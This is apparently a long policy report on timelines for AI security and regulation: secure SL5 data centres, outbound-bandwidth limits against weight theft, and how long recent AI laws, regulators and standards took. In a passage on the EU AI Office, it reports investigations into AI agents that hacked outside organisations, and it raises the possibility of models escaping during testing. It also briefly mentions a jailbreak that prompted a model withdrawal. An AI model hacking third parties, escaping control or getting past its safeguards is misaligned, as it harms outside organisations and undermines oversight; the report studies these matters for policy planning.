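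For buildings, the programme would begin with a feasibility study that also looks at converting existing sites. Small pilot sites would follow, which could run finished models but not train new ones. The government and industry would then jointly build full-scale sites at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and private partners would help operate them, as they do at the national laboratories.

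Nevo does not estimate how long each step would take. Judging by Oak Ridge, two to three years might be enough for the study and a small pilot, and the full-scale sites would come well afterwards. Even the pilot would be useful, because in an emergency it could house a model found after training to be too dangerous to leave where it was.

### Is SL5 attainable, and at what price?

Attackers have breached even US intelligence agencies, which gives some support to the RAND experts who thought the strongest states unstoppable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) provides part of the answer. It presents a design for SL5 sites that run trained models, and concludes that companies or governments could build them today with proven technology. The design's protections include data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction.

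This changes RAND's 2024 judgement, but only for a narrow use. The sites would have limited connections and fixed software, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilots. They could not support the task force's main case, a company that trains new models and constantly changes its code. RAND still recommends detailed design and prototyping first, so construction is yet to come. If a pilot could use existing AI chips and took one year to build instead of two, the schedule above would shrink from five years to four.

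The other objection is that SL5 would cripple a company's research. Engineers can easily find work elsewhere, and few want to move to a remote, guarded site. Thiergart expects that the strict separation of information used in most US secret programmes would reduce productivity too much for AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that protecting research ideas as well as weights could mean restricting remote work, travel and communication.

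Nevo replies that most staff never need to read the weights directly, so the harshest rules would affect only small groups. This argument fits RAND's version of SL5 better than the task force's draft, which would have everyone on the SL5 Network work in shielded rooms. But the draft allows those rooms to be in cities such as San Francisco, so engineers could stay where they live.

The limit on outgoing data may be harder to work under. To make stealing a one-terabyte model (again counted as 100 gigabytes) take ten years, the enclave could send out only about 300 bytes a second for all users together. That is about 50 words of plain text a second, roughly what one copy of a model writes. A model ten times the size would allow 500 words a second, still far too little to serve the public or to run thousands of AI researchers in the ordinary way.

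Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to work within the limit. The developer can move data-heavy work into the enclave, strip out the model's reasoning before sending its answers, or send out only the plan for an experiment and have weaker models outside run it. Nobody has published a test of how much research a company could do this way. Long before the building is ready, a developer could measure this by imposing the limit on one team for a few months.

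## Passing a law and bringing it into force

Frontier developers have voluntarily adopted most of the security measures described so far, but some stricter ones, such as special screening of staff, may need a new law. Recent AI laws have taken between eight months and more than seven years to go from first proposal to full effect. One emergency order took effect within hours, under a law that Congress had passed in 2018.

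A law goes through five stages. Officials or legislators draft it, a legislature passes it, it enters into force, its duties begin to apply, and an authority enforces them. The third and fourth stages are easy to confuse. A law in force is legally valid, but its duties may start to apply later, and companies can carry on as before until they do.

It is hard to date a country's decision to adopt a law, because several bodies have to agree. The durations below therefore start either when someone publicly proposes the law or at its final approval, and end when its main duties apply. Those that start at the proposal include time spent on failed attempts, because someone trying to pass a law can't know in advance which bill will succeed.

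### The EU AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act's most extensive duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses loan applications, sorts job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. Companies that supply these systems must manage the risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make sure people can oversee the systems.

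A proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, approve the same text. Approval of the AI Act took 38 months, until June 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but companies had until 2 August 2026 to meet the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, and until August 2027 for high-risk systems inside products such as lifts and medical devices.

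Shortly before the first of these dates, the EU postponed both, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, explains that the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The duties for stand-alone systems will now apply six years and seven months after the Commission proposed them, and those for products after seven years and three months. Passing the Act took just under half of the six years and seven months.

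Many systems on the market will not have to comply even in December 2027. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Planners who need a law to cover systems already in use should check for such a clause.

The postponement does not affect the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, the rules that matter most to frontier developers. These have applied since August 2025, four years and three months after the original proposal. Legislators added them during the negotiations on that proposal.

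### An amendment in eight months

The EU changed the dates much faster than it had passed the Act. The European Commission published its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, on 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and the negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament and the Council gave their final approval in June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

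In the last 81 days, after negotiators had settled the substance, lawyers and translators checked the text, Parliament and the Council held their final votes, and the EU published the law. EU laws normally enter into force 20 days after publication, but legislators cut this to three days because the law was urgent. An ordinary EU law would probably need at least three months for these formalities.

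The approaching deadline helped the change pass quickly. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, its announcement of the final vote, explains that legislators gave the new dates "utmost priority" because the duties were about to apply. The change also gave companies more time instead of imposing a burden on them. The eight months it took are therefore weak evidence of how fast the EU could pass new duties.

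The same amendment contains a better example, a ban on AI systems that make nude images of real people without their consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported that the ban followed a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Parliament included the ban in its position in March 2026, and it took effect within nine months, in December. Legislators could attach the short prohibition to a bill already in progress, and it did not have to wait for technical standards.

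The Commission originally wanted a flexible start date for the high-risk duties. CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) explains that the duties would have applied to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and guidance were ready, and to products after 12 months. The latest possible dates were December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Parliament and the Council turned these into fixed dates to make the timetable more predictable.

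Under the Commission's plan, a confirmation in January 2027 would have started the duties for stand-alone systems in July, five months earlier than they will now apply. With fixed dates, companies know when they have to be ready, but finishing the standards early no longer brings the duties forward. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to enforce the duties without them or pass another amendment.

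### California's two attempts

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. As first written, it would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release and determine that the models lacked hazardous capabilities, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from the technology industry.

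Wiener introduced the successor, SB 53, on 7 January 2025. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) describes how the bill drew on the recommendations of a working group on AI policy, which published its report in June. The legislature passed the bill on 13 September. Newsom signed it 16 days later, and it entered into force on 1 January 2026.

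SB 53 took just under a year from introduction to entry into force. Counted from the introduction of SB 1047, the earlier bill that failed, the process took about 23 months, almost twice as long.

The second bill also requires less. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and they may not punish whistleblowers. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would also have required audits by outside firms and a "kill switch" for certain AI systems. The duty to publish safety frameworks took effect in January 2026, but outside audits were still not compulsory in December 2026, 34 months after SB 1047 was introduced.

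There is little public evidence yet of how well SB 53 works. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state will publish yearly summaries of the incident reports from 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025), so outsiders will get their first official overview about three years after SB 1047, at the earliest.

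### New York's repair before the start

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI models, in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until 19 December, after legislators had agreed with her to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

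The legislature took up the amendment on 6 January 2026 and passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, more than 18 months after the legislature first voted for it. In California, the same interval was three and a half months.

Besides clarifying the law, legislators used this time to cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeated one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendments brought both the penalties and the definition of a large developer closer to California's. A long gap between a law's passage and its effective date therefore gives legislators time to weaken the law as well as correct it.

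### The missing federal law

As of December 2026, no US federal law imposes general safety duties on frontier developers. The broadest bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Representative Jay Obernolte sponsors with support from Democrats, including Lori Trahan. Obernolte and Trahan published a draft in early June 2026, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported, and Obernolte introduced the bill seven weeks later. The bill would require the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

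There are several alternatives to the bill. One would have the Energy Department test advanced models, and another would require a kill switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working on a third with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, based on a bill they had got through committee in the previous Congress, which ended in January 2025. By September 2026 they had not released the text of the new bill.

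Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that no bill had enough support to pass. President Trump had called the danger a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson thought companies could regulate themselves. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window to pass anything before the November elections was "essentially shut".

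Democrats won both houses in those elections and take control in January 2027. Any bill not passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced. Members of the new Congress are keen to regulate AI, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that a bill will also have to survive a presidential veto. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees this as an opportunity for light regulation. Supporters of stricter rules would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.

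If a federal bill were introduced in January 2027 and moved as fast as SB 53, companies would have to comply from about January 2028. If the president vetoed it and its supporters had to start again under the next president in January 2029, the veto would delay compliance by two years, to January 2030. Both dates are optimistic, since Congress has not yet passed any comparable law.

A federal law could also suspend earlier state laws. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on AI development for three years, which has made it unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against an earlier proposal to block state AI laws for ten years, according to ML Strategies' *AI Policy and Semiconductor Outlook* (2026). Planners who rely on SB 53 or the RAISE Act should allow for the possibility that these laws will stop applying.

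### Two models withdrawn in an evening

On 12 June 2026, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

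The department could act this fast because the legislation was already in place. It most likely relied on regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, although the government did not publish its legal basis. Normally an agency has to publish a draft rule and consider comments before imposing a new requirement. The export regulations let the department skip these steps by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which notifies it that it needs a licence from then on. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

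But existing powers may not cover a new problem. Export law most clearly covers model weights, which people who use a model over the internet never receive, so it is unclear whether remote use counts as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law already covered it.

The department had also given up a clearer basis for controlling the weights. As an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains, a Biden administration rule would have added model weights to the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. A planner who counts on an existing power therefore has to check that it covers the case and is not about to be repealed.

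The government lifted the order on 1 July. By then it was setting up a more regular process through a June executive order, which invited developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The president had planned a 90-day window but dropped it after industry leaders objected, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. The executive order ruled out compulsory licensing. Just Security points out that the president would have needed an existing statutory power or a new law to introduce it lawfully.

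The review became hard to refuse in practice. The think tank CEPA concluded that the action against Anthropic had turned voluntary review into required oversight. The government reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The president thus got something close to a licensing system in about two months, but it may be less durable than a statute because a later president can withdraw an executive order without Congress.

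### What separates fast from slow

The table compares these cases on both clocks, with durations rounded to the nearest month where the records allow.

| Measure | First proposal | Final approval | Main duties apply | From first proposal | From final approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 | 79 months | 42 months |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems in products | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2028 | 87 months | 50 months |
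| EU amendment: new dates | November 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026 | 8 months | 1 month |
| California: SB 1047, then SB 53 | February 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 23 months | 3 months |
| New York: RAISE Act | Before June 2025 | March 2026 | January 2027 | More than 18 months | 9 months |
| US federal frontier law | June 2026 (FRONTIER Act draft) | None | None | Still running | Not started |
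| US export order | No public proposal | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Unknown | Hours |

Using an existing legal power saves the most time. The export order needed no vote, and its only step on the public record was a letter. Counted from the 2018 act, the order would have taken about eight years, longer than the AI Act took.

The need for later rules probably explains much of the difference in lead time between California and the EU. SB 53 itself specifies what developers must publish and report, so they could begin three months after the governor signed it. The AI Act's high-risk duties are more general, and companies were waiting for standards to turn them into concrete steps.

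A narrow scope also helps a law move quickly, because the law has fewer opponents and needs fewer exceptions. SB 53 puts most of its duties on a handful of large companies, while the AI Act covers many industries in 27 countries. But SB 53 was also milder, and a single state passed it. There are too few cases to tell how much each of these differences contributed to its speed.

A crisis can shorten lead times if a measure is ready to use. The Grok scandal came while an AI bill was already before Parliament, and the alarm about Fable 5 reached a department that could send a letter the same day. In September 2026, by contrast, Congress passed no law despite stark warnings from the AI industry, because neither party had agreed on a plan. Preparing a bill is therefore useful even when it has no immediate chance of passing.

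A law's start date can also slip after the law has passed. California, like the EU, has postponed an AI law: the AI Transparency Act was originally due to take effect in January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025). An official start date is therefore not guaranteed, especially if companies cannot comply until someone else finishes a standard or sets up an office.

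Two years from the first bill is a reasonable planning assumption for a state law that mainly requires companies to publish and report. A broad law that needs new standards and new authorities may take more than six years, judging by the AI Act. All the laws in the table except the federal one eventually passed, so both figures are too low for a bill that might fail.

### Does haste make bad law?

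The order against Anthropic shows what can go wrong when a government acts within hours. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was based on a single report of a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) rather than on a formal test or an agreed threshold.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, described it as making a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. No agreed procedure existed for settling the question before the models went offline. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it may have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

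New York's legislature approved a text that the governor considered too vague, and revising it delayed the law. If companies can't tell what a law requires, some will do too much and others too little, and the courts may take years to decide what it means.

However, laws that take years to pass can also contain mistakes. Legislators worked on the AI Act for more than three years, but the 2026 amendment still had to rewrite the Act's definition of a "safety component" because companies could not tell whether it covered their systems. The amendment also corrected an error in the rules for checking that high-risk systems comply. SB 53 passed in under nine months, but legislators could draw on an expert report and the debate over SB 1047. The law also has a yearly review, so the state can find and correct mistakes sooner. Preparation seems to matter more than the time a bill spends in the legislature.

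Much of what critics disliked about the June order came from the lack of an earlier law. Rozenshtein argues that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar call for the government to have the power to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

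A legislature could spend two years on a law on banning dangerous AI models and still make fast action possible, by deciding in advance who tests a model, which results justify a ban and how a company can appeal. The government could then act within days of a bad test result, and the company would know what it had to fix. This only works if the legislature starts well before the danger arrives.

The drawback of starting early is that legislators have to write rules for models that do not exist yet. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and a year and a half later ChatGPT made these models the centre of the debate. Legislators can avoid some guesswork by leaving technical details to a regulator, but companies then have to wait for the regulator's rules as well.

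## Building a regulator that can inspect and enforce

A US regulator for frontier AI would probably need three to eight years to become fully effective after Congress passed the law creating it. By then it could make developers submit their models for testing, keep a dangerous model off the market and punish a company that refused to comply. This estimate is based on the records of AI bodies and older agencies, none of which is a close match.

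An agency can do little before it has legal authority, a budget and someone in charge. It then has to hire technical staff, get access to the models, develop tests and write rules precise enough to enforce. Most of this can happen in parallel. While the agency is still recruiting, its first engineers can practise on models that anyone can download, and its lawyers can draft the rules.

Other steps have to wait. An agency cannot demand a company's documents until a law allows it to, or punish anyone for breaking a rule that is not yet final. It also doesn't know whether a rule is legally sound until a court has upheld it.

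### Testing by agreement

The UK government announced an AI taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million of funding, as Computer Weekly reported. It appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair, and he reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. According to the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the taskforce had the same delegated authority as the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought the country's Covid vaccines.

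By September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) was describing itself as a "start-up inside government". At the end of October, Hogarth (2023) reported that the taskforce had tripled its research team and was working with 11 partner organisations. The taskforce then became what is now the AI Security Institute, which published its first test results on commercial models in May 2024, 13 months after the original announcement.

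The AI Security Institute now has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release. The government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

But more than three and a half years after the announcement, the institute still has no power to compel anyone, so a developer can refuse to hand over a model. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding powers, and the minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A year later, the government was only exploring stronger legal protections, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

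The US body started about as quickly. The government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and a year later the institute published its first pre-release test of a model, jointly with its British counterpart. In June 2025 the Commerce Department gave it a new mandate focused on national security and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

CAISI has since fallen behind the UK institute, which has almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI has about $15 million this year, but IFP estimates that it needs $84 million a year to do all the AI readiness work the administration's plan assigns to it. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

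CAISI has faced political problems as well as financial ones. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised reports of this with two White House officials. The ban may not have covered foreign models, since NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists an assessment of a Chinese model released that month.

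CAISI also seems to have tested Anthropic's newest model days before the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw it, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. No one in the federal government or at the AI companies is required to act on CAISI's findings. A government can get competent testing in about a year, but testing by agreement works only as long as the companies and the government in power want it.

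### Power to compel

The EU's AI Office shows how much longer it can take to get binding powers. The European Commission established the office on 24 January 2024, according to *EU AI Office* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database. By August 2025 the office had worked with companies on a voluntary code of practice, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had begun to apply. But the office could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, 30 months after its creation.

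According to Christoph (2026), *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can now demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order the company to fix the problem or take the model off the market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to provide information or access can cost up to 1 per cent or €7.5 million.

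The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers to do so began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Most of the 30 months therefore came from the law's timetable rather than from delay by the office, and another legislature could choose a shorter timetable. But the office used the time to prepare, so it might not have been ready much earlier.

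The office was still short of staff in August. The European Commission (2026), in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, notes that the panel of 60 independent experts who support the office had only recently held its first meeting. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the office had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 people for enforcement, depending on the 2027 budget. Even if all the new staff joined those two teams, the teams would total 110 people, while Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

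In September 2026 a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), it is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them. Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. An agency can therefore have powers, staff and a live case without knowing whether the law covers that case.

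A regulator may take much longer to impose its first penalty than to make its first request. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the law's duties taking effect in August 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. It fined X in December 2025, about two years after opening the case. The team that handled the case was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition law.

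| Body | Set up or announced | First major output | Power to compel developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | April 2023 | Published test results after 13 months | None by December 2026 |
| US CAISI | November 2023 | Published test results after 12 months | None by December 2026 |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | Code of practice in use after 18 months | After 30 months |

### Two fast starts

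Governments have built much larger agencies in about a year. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to take over airport security checks. The Aviation and Transportation Security Act became law on 19 November 2001 and gave the agency one year to replace private screeners with federal ones. The TSA met the deadline, with more than 40,000 passenger screeners at over 400 airports.

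The TSA is a poor model for an AI regulator, however. The act required only 40 hours of classroom teaching and 60 hours of on-the-job training, so the TSA could recruit from the general public. An AI regulator needs people whom frontier developers also want to hire, and IFP thinks the regulator would have to pay some of them more than the normal federal maximum. Hiring enough staff also did not guarantee that the TSA's checks worked. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got fake weapons and explosives past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

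The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices banks and lenders, is a closer match for an AI regulator because its staff examine complex companies. Congress created it in July 2010 after the financial crisis. It opened a year later and announced its first public enforcement action in July 2012, against the bank Capital One. The bureau took over staff and powers from existing agencies. It gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so it did not have to wait for a yearly budget vote. An AI regulator would have fewer existing powers to inherit.

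The CFPB's main delay was political. Senators blocked the appointment of a director, so the bureau had none until January 2012, 18 months after the law passed. Until then, it could not fully use its new powers over companies other than banks, such as payday lenders. One head of CAISI lasted only four days, which suggests that an AI agency could have similar trouble.

### Rules that survive in court

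Writing the rules is often the slowest part of building a regulator. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers the 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. OSHA took an average of 93 months from publicly starting work on a standard to issuing the final version, including 39 months after it had published a proposal. The quickest standard took 15 months and the slowest took 19 years.

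Before OSHA can propose a rule, its staff have to show that employers in every affected industry can comply and can afford to. They visit workplaces, but usually only those whose owners agree. If they need a survey, designing it and getting it approved takes at least a year. The required consultation with small businesses adds about eight months. After proposing the rule, OSHA takes written comments and holds a public hearing, where opponents may cross-examine witnesses.

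The quickest of the 58 rules shows why OSHA is so careful. It took 15 months and set or updated exposure limits for more than 400 air contaminants. In 1992 a court struck down the whole rule because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk. But another quick rule, on protective frames for vehicles that might roll over, took 18 months, and neither a court nor Congress overturned it.

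Deadlines helped OSHA finish standards faster. The nine standards for which Congress or the courts set a timetable took 55 months on average, about half as long as the rest. Congress also exempted OSHA from some of the usual steps in at least three of those cases, so the deadlines do not explain the whole difference. Extra staff can speed up one rule at the expense of others. OSHA assigned nearly 50 people from its standards office to a rule about strain injuries, when a rule usually has about five people in total, and finished it a year after proposing it. Work on other standards suffered, and Congress then cancelled the rule.

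Emergency rules have rarely avoided the problem. OSHA issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or struck down at least part of five. In one case, OSHA estimated that a lower limit on asbestos would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths from six months' exposure, but the court found the projection too uncertain. An AI regulator would often have to rely on even less certain projections, because it would be trying to prevent harms that have never happened. Its founding law would need to specify what evidence is enough to justify an emergency rule.

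OSHA is probably slower than an AI regulator would be. According to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, OSHA takes 50 per cent longer than the Environmental Protection Agency to set a standard, and two to five times as long as some other agencies. It also covers almost every US industry, while an AI regulator would deal with a handful of companies. GAO describes a more encouraging example in the mine safety agency, which oversees one industry, inspects every mine at least twice a year, and has issued five emergency rules since 1987 without a legal challenge.

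Congress let OSHA adopt existing industry standards without public comment during the agency's first two years, and a similar shortcut might suit AI. OSHA adopted a great many standards this way, and most had not changed decades later. Rules for AI would go out of date much faster, so a law that copied this shortcut would also need to require regular updates.

### An aviation regulator for AI

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier AI the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three dangers. The government could then block a dangerous model or reverse its release. Developers would also have to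 protect their weights and promptly report safety incidents.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets the computing threshold at 10^25 operations. The rules would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthropic suggests that governments could begin with lighter oversight and make it stricter as models and testing methods improve.

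Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. It also predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its own position. The size limits weaken this objection because they would exempt small competitors, but a company near the limits might still struggle with the costs.

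Amodei had favoured waiting because, he writes, nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so early rules might have missed the worst ones. Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. Waiting was a reasonable way to avoid bad rules, but it also meant that nobody had started to build the agency by the time the risks became clear.

The table shows estimates of how long the full version would take after Congress passes the law. These assume that the agency can't write the rules until it has a head and its first experts, and can't start enforcement until the rules are in place.

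| Stage | Low | High | Basis for the low figure | Basis for the high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint a head and hire the first experts | 6 months | 18 months | UK taskforce, with a chair and a research team after about five months | CFPB, from the law to its first director |
| Write binding rules on testing and blocking | 18 months | 55 months | OSHA's quickest rule that was not thrown out | OSHA's average when it had a deadline |
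| Run compulsory tests and complete a first enforcement case | 12 months | 24 months | CFPB, from opening to first public action | European Commission's case against X |
| Total | 36 months | 97 months | | |

The totals are rough. The low one holds only if every stage goes about as well as in the best comparable case. For the high one, every stage would have to go slowly, which is more likely than it sounds because a hostile administration could delay the appointment, the rules and the enforcement. Neither total includes a long court battle like the one over OSHA's air contaminant limits, which a court rejected about three years after OSHA issued them.

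If Congress took up a bill in January 2027 and passed it as quickly as California passed SB 53, the president could sign it in about October 2027. The regulator would then be fully effective in October 2030 at the earliest. If a veto delayed the law by two years and every later stage was slow, the regulator would not be fully effective until November 2037. Amodei wrote that one or two more years of progress at the current rate would probably produce AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If he is right, that AI would probably arrive before the regulator was fully effective, even on the fastest schedule.

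Congress could shorten the rule-making stage by writing the main duties into the law. If this cut rule-making from 18 months to six, the low estimate for the total would fall to two years. Congress could also let the agency block models from its first day, based on evidence the law defines. The agency would then have few staff and untried tests, so it would be more likely to make mistakes and lose in court.

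### Extending CAISI or licensing private evaluators

The government could give the new powers to CAISI instead of founding an agency. CAISI already has specialists and experience testing frontier models, so this could save most of the six to 18 months needed for the first stage. It would not speed up writing the rules. CAISI would also remain part of the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth, and some members of Congress have considered moving it to another department for that reason.

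Several bills would go partway toward creating a regulator that can inspect and enforce. Transformer reports that the AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing tasks into law, making it harder to sideline, and raise its funding to $20 million. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and get more powers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes a Senate bill from September that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

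Private evaluators could do the testing, whichever agency is in charge. Amodei's proposal allows this, with the government authorising and inspecting the evaluators. Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill would have CAISI license them, and would require companies to hire a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. Private firms can pay market salaries and could begin work under contract while the government is still hiring. But Christoph points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, so licensing alone would not create enough of them.

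The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety assessment of the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Third-party evaluators would be more independent than a company's own employees, but they might still go easy on a developer that chooses and pays them. The government could reduce this risk by assigning evaluators to companies and repeating some of their tests, but it would need its own technical staff to repeat them.

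The fastest sensible route is probably to fund CAISI properly now, let it test models by agreement, and have it draft licensing rules while Congress works on the law. Congress could provide the money through the ordinary budget. The president has asked for $27 million for 2027, close to the $26 million that IFP considers the minimum for a useful CAISI. These steps would not give anyone the power to block a model, but the agency that eventually got that power would already have staff who knew how to test models.

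## Writing technical standards

Recent technical standards with legal weight have taken about three and a half to almost eight years from the official request. Voluntary codes and first drafts have taken about a year.

A technical standard turns a general goal into requirements that an engineer can meet and an inspector can check. For example, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but it doesn't specify how a company should measure robustness or how much is enough. Since 1985, EU legislators have set the "essential requirements" and left standards bodies to work out the details.

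Standards are voluntary, but once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, where it publishes its laws, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the matching part of the law. A company may choose another method, but it must then show for itself that the method is good enough. Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that a company following a standard the EU hasn't cited must do the same.

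### From request to citation

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that bring together the national standards bodies of 34 countries. A harmonised standard normally goes through six stages:

1. The European Commission sends a request with a list of subjects and a deadline, which CEN and CENELEC may accept or refuse.
2. A committee of experts writes a draft.
3. The public comments on the draft for about 12 weeks, and the experts then work through the comments.
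4. The national bodies vote on the final text, which takes about eight weeks.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission checks the standard against the law and its own request, then cites it in the Official Journal.

Even after the citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission may withdraw it.

### The AI Act's late standards

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission sent its first request for standards in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, and asked for them by 30 April 2025.

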